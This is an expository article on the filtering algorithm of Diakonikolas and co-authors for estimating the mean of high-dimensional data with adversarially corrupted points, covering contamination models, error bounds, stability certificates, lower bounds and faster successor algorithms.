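# Ilias Diakonikolas and the filtering method for robust estimation

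## Why is it hard to average high-dimensional data when some of it is corrupted?

Filtering is an algorithm for estimating the mean of data with many coordinates when an adversary has replaced some of the points. It finds a direction in which the data vary too much, removes points that are extreme along that direction, and repeats. Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors introduced it in 2016, in a paper that won the 2026 Gödel Prize, an annual award in theoretical computer science. The algorithm belongs to robust statistics, the study of estimators that stay close to the truth when part of the data is wrong. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) write that this matters for biological datasets, in which natural outliers are common, and for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants fake examples in a machine-learning model's training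 data.

The data are n points in d-dimensional space, each a list of d numbers. Their empirical mean is the average taken coordinate by coordinate. Their variance depends on the direction, and is the ordinary variance of the n numbers obtained by projecting every point onto a line in that direction. The empirical covariance matrix Σ is a d-by-d table from which the variance in any direction can be computed. If v is a vector of length 1, the variance in its direction is vᵀΣv. The top eigenvector of Σ is the direction with the largest variance, and the top eigenvalue is that variance. Computers can find both quickly even when d is large.

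If n clean points come from a d-dimensional normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance 1 in every direction, their average is within about √(d/n) of the true mean, and no estimator improves on that by more than a constant factor. But moving a single point by a distance t moves the average by t/n, and t can be arbitrarily large, so one corrupted point can put the average anywhere.

### What the adversary may do

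Most of the work on filtering assumes strong contamination. In this model, an adversary inspects all n points drawn from the distribution of interest and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The algorithm receives the altered set with no indication of which points were replaced. The remaining original points are called inliers, and the planted ones are called outliers. The fraction ε must be below one half, since otherwise the adversary could plant as many points as remain from the original sample.

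Peter Huber, one of the founders of robust statistics, studied a milder model in the 1960s. In Huber's model, each point is drawn independently, from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an unknown error distribution with probability ε. The adversary in this model can only add points and must choose the error distribution before seeing the sample. The strong adversary can also delete points. If it deletes the leftmost inliers, for example, the remaining inliers are biased and are no longer independent draws. An algorithm that can handle the strong adversary can also handle Huber's model and accidental errors.

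### One dimension, and the error that nobody can avoid

For a single column of numbers, the problem has long had a good solution. *Robustness Meets Algorithms* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) traces the history from Ronald Fisher, who in 1922 formulated the principle of maximum likelihood, which is to choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For the mean of a normal distribution, this gives the empirical mean. In 1960 John Tukey showed that estimators that had fallen out of favour did better than maximum likelihood when the data were only approximately normal, and robust statistics grew from his paper.

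The median is the standard example. An adversary can push it upward by replacing εn points below the middle with points above it, but how far above makes no difference. The median moves to the (½ + ε) quantile of the clean data. A normal distribution is dense near its centre, so with variance 1 that quantile is only about 2.5ε from the true mean. If a tenth of the data is corrupted this way, the median is off by about a quarter of a standard deviation, plus the usual sampling error.

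An error of order ε is also the best that any method can guarantee, however much data it has. Suppose two normal distributions have means that differ by a small multiple of ε, so that the distributions are at most 2ε apart in total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event). An equal mixture of the two is then within ε of each. An adversary can therefore turn data from either one into data from the mixture, and no algorithm can then tell which it started from. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane, proves this for any two distributions within 2ε of each other, and similar constructions work for adversaries who can only add or only delete data.

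The floor rises when less is known about the inliers, because the adversary can then hide a difference in the tails:

- If the inliers are only sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails fall off at least as fast as a normal distribution's in every direction, a lump of probability ε may sit at a distance of about √log(1/ε). Its presence or absence changes the mean by order ε√log(1/ε).
- If the inliers merely have bounded covariance, with variance at most 1 in every direction, the lump can sit as far out as 1/√ε. It contributes ε · (1/√ε)² = 1 to the variance, which is just allowed, and √ε to the mean.

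For 1% corruption, these minimum errors are roughly 0.01 for Gaussian data, 0.02 for sub-Gaussian data and 0.1 under bounded covariance, ignoring constants. Without any assumption about the data, the lump could be anywhere, so no method could guarantee an accurate estimate.

The difficulty in high dimensions is computational. None of the three error floors depends on the dimension d, and Diakonikolas and Kane describe a procedure that reaches all of them in any dimension. It estimates the mean robustly along a very fine grid of directions, then finds a point that agrees with all the estimates. But the number of directions grows exponentially with d, so the procedure is too slow to use beyond a handful of coordinates.

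### Why the obvious methods fail

High-dimensional normal data form a thin shell around the mean, unlike one-dimensional normal data, which cluster near it. A point's squared distance from the mean is the sum of d squared deviations, one per coordinate, each averaging 1, so the distance itself is close to √d. With d = 10,000, almost every clean point's distance from the true mean is within a few units of 100.

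Suppose an adversary replaces a random tenth of such a dataset with outliers, all at the same point, one unit above the true mean in every coordinate. In any single coordinate, a value one standard deviation above average is not unusual. The point is also at distance √10,000 = 100 from the mean, which is inside the shell.

Pruning, which removes points that lie too far from the rest, does not help here. Any cut-off that keeps the inliers also keeps the outliers, which shift the average by 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, the textbook's second chapter, uses this example of outliers hidden in the shell to explain why outliers can move the mean a long way even when they can't be detected individually.

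Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives a larger error than the plain average in this example. Each coordinate's median rises by only about 0.14, which would be a good result in one dimension. But all 10,000 medians are off by this amount, so by Pythagoras the total error is about 0.14 × √10,000 = 14.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, treats the space as a whole, but its error can still grow as ε√d, as Lai, Rao and Vempala proved in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016). Imagine each data point pulling on a candidate point with the same force, however far away it is. The outliers all pull one way, with a tenth of the total force. The inliers surround the candidate, so their pulls nearly cancel. The candidate has to move a distance comparable to a tenth of the shell's radius, here about 11 units, before the inliers' combined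 pull balances that of the outliers.

So all three methods can have an error of order ε√d, while the unavoidable error is of order ε. The fraction of bad data they can tolerate at a fixed accuracy therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Tukey proposed a generalisation of the median that does not have this defect. For any candidate point, consider every plane through it and measure the fraction of the data on each side. The smallest such fraction is the point's depth, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025), a set of University of Washington lecture notes, gives a short proof that this works for normal data. Every plane through the true mean has half of the clean distribution on each side, and the adversary can remove at most ε of that, so the true mean has depth at least ½ − ε. If a point is so far from the true mean that some plane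 through it leaves less than ½ − 3ε of the clean data on the outer side, its depth is below ½ − 2ε even if every outlier is on that side, so it cannot be the deepest point. The Tukey median must therefore lie within order ε of the true mean, in any dimension.

Computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every dataset unless P = NP. The best known algorithms take time exponential in the dimension d. Diakonikolas and colleagues knew of no one who had computed it for a dataset of even moderate size in more than six dimensions. Huber had seen the same problem across the field's estimators, and joked that "they break down by failing to give a timely answer". He doubted that theorems and proofs would help, and expected heuristics and judgement to replace them.

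### The way out, 2009 to 2016

Progress came from the observation that an algorithm does not need to find every outlier. Outliers scattered around the shell in random directions mostly cancel out and barely move the mean. They can move it far only if they lie in roughly the same direction, and the data then vary too much along that direction.

Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, had already used this for a different problem. They wanted to learn a rule that labels points by which side of a plane they fall on, using examples that included some forged by an adversary. A simple way to learn such a rule is to multiply each example by its label, +1 or −1, and average the results, but forged examples can spoil that average. Their algorithm finds the direction in which the examples have the most variance. If that variance is suspiciously large, the algorithm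 deletes every example that is extreme along that direction and repeats the search. Once no direction has suspiciously large variance, it averages the remaining examples.

An obvious alternative is to search for clumps, which would catch the pile of outliers in the example above. Klivans and colleagues recount that Adam Kalai and others tried something similar in 2008, removing pairs of examples that lay too close together. For a fixed accuracy, this raised the tolerable fraction of bad data from order 1/√d to roughly 1/d^¼. The variance test tolerates a fraction that shrinks only as 1/log d.

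Two groups then solved the estimation problem, independently and at about the same time. Lai and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, start by discarding or down-weighting distant points, so that the remaining outliers lie within about √d of the mean. The direction of greatest variance, the top eigenvector, may not be the one in which the outliers shift the mean. An adversary can place a few outliers symmetrically at both ends of one axis to inflate the variance there, and use the rest to shift the mean along another. So the algorithm splits the eigenvectors into an upper half, the d/2 directions with the most variance, and a lower half, where the empirical mean is already accurate. A large shift in the lower half would require a large variance there, and therefore at least as much variance in each of the upper d/2 directions, but outliers within √d of the mean cannot produce that much in total.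 The algorithm accepts the average in the lower half, repeats the procedure in the upper half, and takes a median when one dimension remains.

For normal data with equal variance in every direction, the error is of order ε√log d. The logarithm comes from the number of halvings. At d = 10,000, √log d is about 3, while √d is 100, so the practical gain is large, though the error still grows with d. The method also works for distributions with bounded fourth moments, with a larger error of order ε^¾ √log d. The team's code handled 5,000 points in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

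The other group was Diakonikolas, Gautam Kamath, Daniel Kane, Jerry Li, Ankur Moitra and Alistair Stewart. Diakonikolas did part of the work at the University of Edinburgh and is now the Sheldon B. Lubar Professor of computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to his speaker's page, Badger Talks' *Ilias Diakonikolas*. The group's paper first appeared at a conference in 2016; the journal version is Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. Its error guarantees do not depend on d. For normal data with known, equal variances, the error in the mean is of order ε√log(1/ε), within a slowly growing factor of the floor. When both the mean and the covariance are unknown, the algorithm recovers the whole distribution to within order ε log^{3/2}(1/ε) in total variation distance. The original analysis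 needed about d³/ε² points for this, which the group later cut to about d²/ε². These results are stronger for normal data than those of Lai and colleagues, but Lai and colleagues' method applied to a wider range of distributions.

The paper gives two methods. The first is a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. It assigns each point a weight, capped so that no small group can dominate, and looks for weights that make the variance around the true mean close to 1 in every direction. The true mean is unknown, but the paper shows that the top eigenvector of the weighted data can be used to determine, approximately, whether a given set of weights fails and in which direction to correct it. The ellipsoid method, a classical but slow optimisation algorithm, needs only this information to run. The second method, the filter, applies the same eigenvector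 test but removes points instead of reweighting them, and requires no computation heavier than approximating eigenvectors.

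## How does the filter decide which points to remove?

Outliers that shift the mean must also increase the variance. Suppose outliers make up a fraction ε of the data and shift the mean by δ in some direction. Their average displacement in that direction must be δ/ε. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the outliers add at least about ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. With ε = 0.1, a shift of 1 adds about 10 to a variance that should be 1. A shift of 0.1 adds only about 0.1, which is easy to miss. But an error of that size is close to the unavoidable minimum.

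So once no direction has too much variance, the remaining outliers cannot have moved the mean far, and the algorithm can safely return that mean.

### Stability

To turn this into a proof, one has to say how clean data behave, including after an adversary has deleted some of them. Diakonikolas and Kane use a condition called stability. Assume that the true variance is 1 in every direction (rescaling the data reduces any other known covariance to this case). A clean sample is (ε, δ)-stable if the following holds for every direction v and every subset that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points:

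- the subset's mean along v is within δ of the true mean;
- the subset's average squared distance from the true mean along v is within δ²/ε of 1.

For normal data, the most damaging deletions are in the tails. With ε = 0.1, deleting the largest tenth of the values along v moves the mean by about 0.2, and deleting the tenth farthest from the centre lowers the variance from 1 to about 0.62. As ε shrinks, the shift in the mean is of order ε√log(1/ε) and the drop in variance is of order ε log(1/ε), so a δ of order ε√log(1/ε) satisfies both conditions. The same δ works for any sub-Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction. Under bounded covariance, δ is of order √ε. Then δ²/ε is a constant, so the second condition allows the variance to be off by up to a constant.

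### The certificate

Stability leads to a test we can run on the corrupted data. If the clean sample is (ε, δ)-stable and the corrupted data's covariance has top eigenvalue at most 1 + λ, then its empirical mean is within O(δ + √(ελ)) of the true mean, where O(x) means at most a constant times x.

The proof is short. Split the corrupted data T into the remaining inliers, with mean μ_in and covariance Σ_in, and the outliers, with mean μ_out and covariance Σ_out. The covariance of the whole is a weighted average of the two covariances, plus a term for the gap between the means:

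Σ_T = (1 − ε)Σ_in + εΣ_out + ε(1 − ε)(μ_in − μ_out)(μ_in − μ_out)ᵀ

In the direction of the gap, whose length is D, the variance on the left side is at most 1 + λ. On the right, stability makes the first term at least about (1 − ε)(1 − δ²/ε), the second term cannot be negative, and the third equals ε(1 − ε)D². Rearranging gives D = O(δ/ε + √(λ/ε)). The outliers shift the empirical mean away from μ_in by εD, which is O(δ + √(ελ)), and μ_in is within δ of the true mean by the first stability condition.

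The inliers alone would pass this test because stability keeps their top eigenvalue below 1 + δ²/ε. The algorithm can therefore aim for a λ of order δ²/ε, which makes the error bound O(δ).

### The algorithm, with an example

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, give a template that covers the main versions of the filter:

1. Discard points so far from the rest that they cannot be inliers.
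2. Compute the empirical mean and covariance of the remaining points, and approximate the top eigenvalue and top eigenvector v.
3. If the top eigenvalue is below a threshold, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise project every point x onto v and score it by its squared distance from the empirical mean along v, g(x) = (v · (x − μ_T))².
5. Remove points according to their scores, and return to step 2.

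The average score equals the top eigenvalue, so if a direction has too much variance, the sum of its scores is too high.

Suppose d = 10,000, ε = 0.1, and all the outliers are at one point, at distance r from the true mean. Ignoring sampling error, the outliers move the mean by 0.1r, and the covariance formula gives a variance of 0.9 + 0.09r² in the direction of that point.

| Distance of outliers | Shift of the mean | Variance in that direction | Outliers' share of total score |
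|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 901 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.71 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 8% |

The first row repeats the earlier example of outliers hidden in the shell, and the variance test detects them at once. At distance 3 the excess variance is much smaller but still visible. At distance 1 the variance is slightly below normal, so the filter keeps the outliers, but they move the mean by only 0.1.

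The worst case for the filter lies between the last two rows. If the threshold is 1 + ε log(1/ε), which is 1.23 here, a cluster of outliers can sit up to about 1.9 away without triggering another round, causing an error of about 0.19. Sampling noise alone gives even a million clean points in 10,000 dimensions a top eigenvalue of about 1.2, so the threshold can only be this tight with a very large sample.

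### Removing points beyond a tail bound

Inliers can have high scores too, so no rule can remove only outliers. It is enough to remove more outliers than inliers.

If the inliers are sub-Gaussian, few of them can lie far from the mean in any direction. For a normal distribution with variance 1, the fraction farther than t from the mean is at most 2e^(−t²/2). The tail-bound filter searches for a distance t beyond which the data contain at least four times as many points as this limit allows, with a small correction for sampling error. It then removes every point beyond t. Most of the removed points must be outliers, because so few inliers lie that far from the mean.

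Such a t exists whenever the variance is well above 1. If no such t existed, the outliers' tail would be at most a few times heavier than a normal tail, and an ε-fraction of points with such a tail adds only order ε log(1/ε) to the variance, too little to exceed the threshold.

The filter has to measure distances from the empirical mean, which the outliers have displaced, so it moves the cut-off outward by 3√(ελ), where 1 + λ is the top eigenvalue. In the example with outliers at distance 100, this adds about 28 to the cut-off, bringing it to 33. The inliers lie around 10 units from the displaced mean and the outliers lie 90 units from it, so the filter removes every outlier and no inliers in a single round.

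With outliers at distance 3, the same formula gives no valid cut-off because the constants in the proof are too conservative. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation removed no outliers in many realistic settings. They replaced the fixed constant in the tail bound with one chosen by binary search so that the filter discards between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the data. They also got better accuracy by measuring distances along v from the median instead of the mean.

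### Removing points at random

Bounded covariance gives no comparable tail bound, so a few inliers may lie very far out, and a fixed cut-off might delete mostly inliers. The randomised filter avoids this by removing each point x with probability f(x)/max f, where f is a non-negative score and max f is the highest score in the current data. The highest-scoring point is removed with probability 1, so every round removes at least one point.

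The rule works if the outliers account for at least half of the total score. In each round, the expected number of points removed from either group is that group's total score divided by max f, so the filter removes at least as many outliers as inliers in expectation.

An unlucky round can still remove many inliers, and the losses could build up. To bound them, let B be the number of inliers missing plus the number of outliers still present. B starts at no more than 2εn, since the adversary has deleted up to εn inliers and planted as many outliers. Removing an inlier raises B by 1 and removing an outlier lowers it by 1, so the expected value of B never rises between rounds. Because B also cannot be negative, it has at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching three times its starting value. So with probability at least 2/3, no more than 6εn inliers are ever missing, and the certificate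 still applies with 6ε in place of ε.

For bounded covariance, the squared distance g can itself serve as the score. The 2018 version stops once the top eigenvalue is at most 9. If the eigenvalue is above 9, the outliers hold roughly three quarters of the total score or more, because the inliers' variance is at most 2 once a few extreme inliers are counted as outliers. The algorithm then draws one random number Z between 0 and 1 with density 2z, which makes larger values more likely, and removes every point whose distance along v is at least Z times the largest distance. Each point's probability of removal is therefore its score divided by the maximum score. For example, a point at half the largest distance is removed with probability ¼.

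When the inliers' variance is known to be 1 and the filter should detect a small excess, squared distances no longer work well enough as scores. In the example with outliers at distance 3, the outliers account for only 43% of the total squared distance, because nine tenths of the points are inliers and each contributes a little. Diakonikolas and Kane's universal filter keeps the score g(x) for the εn highest-scoring points and sets it to zero for all others. If the inliers are normal, this raises the outliers' share in the example to about 89%.

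The general argument relies only on stability. Under this condition, deleting any εn inliers leaves the inliers' variance within δ²/ε of 1, so those εn points cannot contribute much more than 2δ²/ε to it. If the top eigenvalue exceeds 1 + 8δ²/ε, the outliers contribute at least about 5δ²/ε, more than half of the remaining score. The universal filter therefore works for both sub-Gaussian and heavier-tailed data. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) still uses the same cut-off and random removal, applying them to means with few non-zero coordinates.

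The filter can also work without randomness. University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025) gives every point a weight, initially 1/n, and multiplies it in each round by 1 − g(x)/max g. As long as the outliers hold more than half of the weighted score, they lose more weight than the inliers do. The outliers' total weight is only ε, so the inliers cannot lose more than ε. The proof in these notes works for ε up to about 0.134. Beyond that, the shift in the mean could raise the inliers' scores so much that the outliers' share might fall below half.

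### How accurate the result is, and how much data it takes

The error is O(δ), so the guarantees depend only on the value of δ and how large a sample must be to be stable with that δ. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors in the number of points. The last two columns are for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01.

| Assumption on the inliers | Points needed | Error | Points, example | Error, example |
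|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | d/ε² | ε√log(1/ε) | 100 million | 0.02 |
| Bounded fourth moments, variance 1 in every direction | d/ε^1.5 | ε^¾ | 10 million | 0.03 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | d/ε | √ε | 1 million | 0.1 |

Each error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its class of distributions. The filter needs less data under the weaker assumptions only because its guaranteed accuracy is lower.

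The early analyses guaranteed these errors with a fixed probability such as 2/3 or 9/10. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, showed that the unchanged filter does much better. Under bounded covariance, its error exceeds a constant times (√(d log d/n) + √ε + √(log(1/τ)/n)) with probability at most τ. With a million points and τ set to one in a million, the last term is only about 0.004. Averaging the data in random groups before filtering removes the log d factor, but the error then stays at order √ε even if the inliers are normal.

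### Why normal data are harder than they should be

For normal data, the filter's error is of order ε√log(1/ε), which is larger than the unavoidable error of order ε, because the adversary can delete inliers as well as add outliers. If ε is again 0.1, the adversary can delete the tenth of the inliers farthest from the centre along some direction, which lowers their variance to 0.62. It can then put the outliers 2.2 units away and bring the total variance back to 1. The variance test detects nothing, and the mean is off by 0.22. Without the deletions, outliers 1.05 units away are enough to bring the total variance back to 1, and they shift the mean by only about half as much.

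Higher moments would expose this trick, but checking them in 10,000 dimensions takes a lot of computation. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, give strong evidence that this difficulty is unavoidable. Their result concerns statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual points and use only averages of functions over the distribution, each known to within a small error. The filter fits this description, since means, variances and the fraction of points beyond a cut-off are all averages. The paper constructs corrupted distributions that differ from a normal distribution only along one hidden direction, and whose low moments match the normal ones even there, so queries give almost no information about where that direction is. As a result, any statistical-query algorithm that improves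 on ε√log(1/ε) by more than a constant factor under strong contamination needs more than polynomial time.

This does not cover every algorithm, though all methods then known with non-trivial guarantees for this problem could run on such queries. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) extends the barrier to sum-of-squares programs, a powerful family of semidefinite programs. Programs of moderate size fail without roughly d^((k+1)/2) samples, where k is √log(1/ε) rounded down.

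The barrier is about computing time, since slow methods reach an error of order ε with no more data than usual. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart give one such method, a filter that uses higher moments and whose running time nearly matches their lower bound. If the adversary can only add points, a polynomial-time algorithm also reaches an error of order ε. It filters while many eigenvalues are slightly too large. Once only a few are, it searches exhaustively in their directions and uses the empirical mean in the rest.

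### What the user has to know in advance

The filter as described takes ε as an input. It also needs the scale of the inliers, because whether a variance is too large depends on how much the inliers normally vary. In practice, users don't know ε and have to guess it. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the error bound is larger than necessary.

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, handle an unknown ε by running the algorithm for a range of guesses, each for example 10% smaller than the last. Let e(β) be the guaranteed error when the guess β is at least the true ε. The method picks the smallest β whose estimate lies within e(β) + e(β′) of the estimate for every larger guess β′. The true ε passes this check because its estimate and those for larger guesses are all close to the true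 mean. The chosen guess is therefore no larger than ε, and its estimate is within 2e(ε) of the estimate for ε, which puts it within 3e(ε) of the true mean. Not knowing ε thus raises the error bound by about a factor of 3 and requires extra runs.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia note that essentially the same filter also works under bounded covariance without a known limit on the variance, as long as ε is given. But no method works if both are unknown. Suppose nine tenths of the values are 0 and one tenth are some large number. The data might be clean and widely spread, or the true distribution might always give 0 and a tenth of the data might be corrupt. The mean is different in these two cases, but the data can't show which one is true.

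In *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (November 2026), Oliveira, Rico and Thompson study reweighting methods that descend from the filter and compute one top eigenvector per step. These methods relax a further requirement by adapting to how heavy the inliers' tails are. They reach the best rate for any number of bounded moments without the user supplying that number or the bound. They still need a trimming level slightly above the true fraction of outliers and below one third.

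The covariance is the harder obstacle. The methods reach the best rate if the covariance is known or the variance is equal in every direction, even at an unknown level. If the variance differs between directions in an unknown way, the error returns to order √ε, however light the tails. Oliveira and colleagues cite statistical-query lower bounds, which suggest that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can do better with substantially fewer than d² samples.

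Judging an estimate's accuracy is also much harder than producing a good estimate. In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) study normal data in Huber's milder model, where the user knows only that ε is at most 5%. An efficient algorithm can still estimate the mean with an error of order √(d/n) + ε. But a region that is guaranteed to contain the mean with high probability must have a width of order 1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01 and unlimited data, the width is about 0.5, compared with an estimation error of about 0.01, ignoring constants. The region has to be wide even if the data are clean, because a clean sample can look just like a contaminated one with a different mean. Computing such a region is also hard. In the statistical-query model, a width of 1/√m requires either exponentially many queries or answers so precise that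 they need about d^m samples, up to a constant in the exponent.

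## Why was the first filter slow, and how was nearly-linear time reached?

One round of the filter takes little more time than reading the data. To find the top eigenvector, a program starts from a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix Σ, which stretches it most along the direction of largest variance. The program computes Σv in about nd steps, without writing down the d² entries of Σ, by projecting each centred point onto v and then averaging these points, weighted by their projections. About log d multiplications give a good enough approximation.

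The first filter was slow because it could need many rounds. Suppose d = 1,000, ε = 0.1, and the outliers form ten groups, each with 1% of the data. Each group lies along its own axis, with half its points 30 units above the mean and half 30 units below. The inliers are about √1,000 ≈ 32 units from the mean, so pruning does not help. Each group raises the variance along its axis from about 1 to 9.9. If one axis has slightly more variance than the others, the top eigenvector points along it. The filter removes the group on that axis, whose points get scores of 900, but the other nine groups project to zero and remain, so removing all ten takes ten rounds.

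Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, put the filter's worst case at order d rounds, or about nd² time in total. Computing the ordinary average takes nd time, so protecting against outliers made the computation d times slower. Lai and colleagues' halving method needs only about log d rounds, but each one computes a full set of eigenvectors, which takes order d³ steps.

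### Replacing the filter with semidefinite programs

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm keeps a guess ν for the mean and, instead of filtering, improves it by solving semidefinite programs (SDPs), which are optimisation problems over matrices with no negative eigenvalues.

Assume again that the inliers have variance 1 in every direction. If ν is at distance r from the true mean, the inliers' average squared distance from ν is about 1 + r² in the direction of the error, and about 1 in all perpendicular directions. The algorithm tries to make this quantity small by reweighting the points:

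minimise the top eigenvalue of Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − ν)(xᵢ − ν)ᵀ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/((1 − ε)n).

The 2016 convex program had the unknown true mean in place of ν, so it needed the slow ellipsoid method. When ν is a fixed guess, the problem becomes an ordinary semidefinite program (SDP).

Its minimum measures how good the guess is. The weights on all the outliers can be zero, so outliers cannot raise the minimum. They cannot lower it much either, because the cap forces most of the weight onto inliers. Cheng and colleagues prove that the minimum lies between 1 + 0.9r² and 1 + 1.1r² once r exceeds a constant times √(ε log(1/ε)).

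If the minimum is within order ε log(1/ε) of 1, the algorithm returns the weighted mean. The argument behind the filter's certificate shows that this is safe for any ν. The weighted mean is also much more accurate than the guess. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, a guess within 0.2 of the true mean leads to an estimate within 0.02.

If the minimum is larger, the algorithm uses the dual problem, a second SDP whose solution proves that no choice of weights could have given a smaller value. This solution is a matrix M, equivalent to a set of perpendicular directions with weights that sum to 1. It gives each point the score (x − ν)ᵀM(x − ν), a weighted average of the point's squared distances from ν along those directions. The dual problem is to choose M to maximize the average score after discarding the highest ε-fraction. The best M puts most of the weight on the direction from ν to the true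 mean, because the inliers are centred at distance r along that direction and discarding a few extreme points cannot bring the average down.

The top eigenvector of M is then within about 35° of the right direction. The algorithm estimates r from the value of the SDP and moves ν that far along the eigenvector. If the estimate of r were exact, the new distance would be at most 0.61r. Allowing for errors, it is at most ¾r. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so the algorithm tries both directions and keeps the guess with the smaller SDP value.

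The first guess is the coordinate-wise median, whose error is of order ε√d. Since each round removes at least a quarter of the error, O(log d) rounds are enough. In the earlier example with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the median was off by 14, and twelve rounds would reduce the error to less than 0.5.

The paper proves two theorems for strong contamination with ε below 1/3. Both guarantees hold with probability 9/10 and require about as many points as the filter does. The error is O(ε√log(1/ε)) for sub-Gaussian inliers with variance 1 in every direction, and O(σ√ε) for inliers with variance at most σ² in every direction.

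The running time in both is nd, up to logarithmic factors and a power of 1/ε. Cheng and colleagues call this nearly linear because they treat ε as a constant.

The power of 1/ε comes from the SDP solver. Fast solvers exist for packing and covering SDPs, in which no matrix has a negative eigenvalue. To use them, Cheng and colleagues swap the objective and the constraint. They fix a limit on the second moment, compute how much total weight fits under it, and adjust the limit by binary search until the total is about 1. This total must be accurate to within about ε/10, since otherwise the rescaled weights could exceed their cap by too much. At that accuracy the solver takes time nd/ε⁶. Under bounded covariance, the original SDP would have needed only constant accuracy, so the extra factor comes only from the swap.

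That factor is large. The table compares the bounds for n = 1,000,000, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Bound | Steps | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | nd | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| First filter, worst case | nd² | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| Semidefinite programs | nd/ε⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |

The SDP's running-time bound is better than the filter's only if d exceeds 1/ε⁶, which is a million dimensions at ε = 0.1 and about 1,400 at ε = 0.3. The filter's bound is also a worst case, and the filter can remove a single cluster of outliers in one round. So the result mattered mainly as a proof that robustness need not add a factor of d to the running time. Cheng and colleagues asked in their conclusion whether the dependence on ε could be avoided and whether filtering could be made faster.

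### Scoring many directions at once

Dong, Hopkins and Li answered both questions within a year in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). They kept the filter but changed the scores so that one round acts on every direction with too much variance.

Their method spreads its attention over directions using a matrix U, which, like M above, stands for a set of perpendicular directions with weights adding up to 1. They choose U to maximise α⟨U, Σ⟩ + S(U). The first term is α times the average variance over the chosen directions. The second is the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics that is larger when the weights are more evenly spread. The solution is

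U = exp(αΣ)/tr exp(αΣ),

where exp is the matrix exponential and tr, the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues. Each eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ thus gets a weight proportional to e^(αλ). The score of a point is (x − μ)ᵀU(x − μ), where μ is the empirical mean. If α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is just the squared distance from the mean, divided by d. As α grows without limit, only the top eigenvector counts, as in the first filter.

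In the example with ten groups of outliers, α = 1 gives each of the ten axes a weight of about 0.1, and the other 990 directions share about 1% of the weight. Every outlier then scores about 89, while the inliers average 1. The outliers account for about 91% of the total score, and a single round can deal with all ten groups.

For any U, the inliers' average score is at most about 1, so the original filter's safety argument still holds. Dong and colleagues use the version of the filter that lowers weights, and they combine many small reductions into one. They multiply each weight by (1 − score/maximum score)ᵗ and use binary search to find the smallest t that lowers the average score enough.

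The problem is harder when the outliers' variance differs widely between directions, because one choice of U may miss some outliers. Dong and colleagues handle this with matrix multiplicative weights, a standard technique in optimisation. They replace Σ in the exponent with the sum of the covariance matrices from all previous rounds. A direction whose variance stays high keeps gaining weight until the filter acts on it. After O(log d) rounds, the top eigenvalue has fallen to at most three quarters of its starting value. Repeating this takes about log² d rounds in total, whereas the first filter could need d.

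Computing exp(αΣ) directly would take more than d² steps and a lot of memory, so the algorithm approximates the exponential by a polynomial with about log d terms. It then applies a random projection to about log n dimensions, which nearly preserves all the lengths that the scores depend on. With these two changes, it only has to multiply a few vectors repeatedly by covariance matrices. Each multiplication takes on the order of nd steps, and every score is accurate to within about 10%.

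The total time is nd up to logarithmic factors, for every ε. The errors are of the same order as the original filter's. In the table above, the number of steps would fall from 10¹² to 10⁹, though the hidden constants and logarithms are not small.

Dong and colleagues also tested the scores by themselves, as a way of ranking points by how suspicious they are. They measured performance by the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen inlier, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On InternetAds, a standard dataset in which they used a tenth of outliers, the results with α = 4 were:

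| Scoring method | Probability of ranking an outlier above an inlier |
|---|---|
| Top eigenvector only | 0.539 |
| Quantum entropy | 0.626 |
| Isolation forest | 0.702 |
| Distance from the mean | 0.723 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.853 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.855 |

The new scores detected outliers better than the top eigenvector did, but worse than every other method compared. In this dataset, individual outliers are far from their neighbours, so they can be found without looking for a shared direction.

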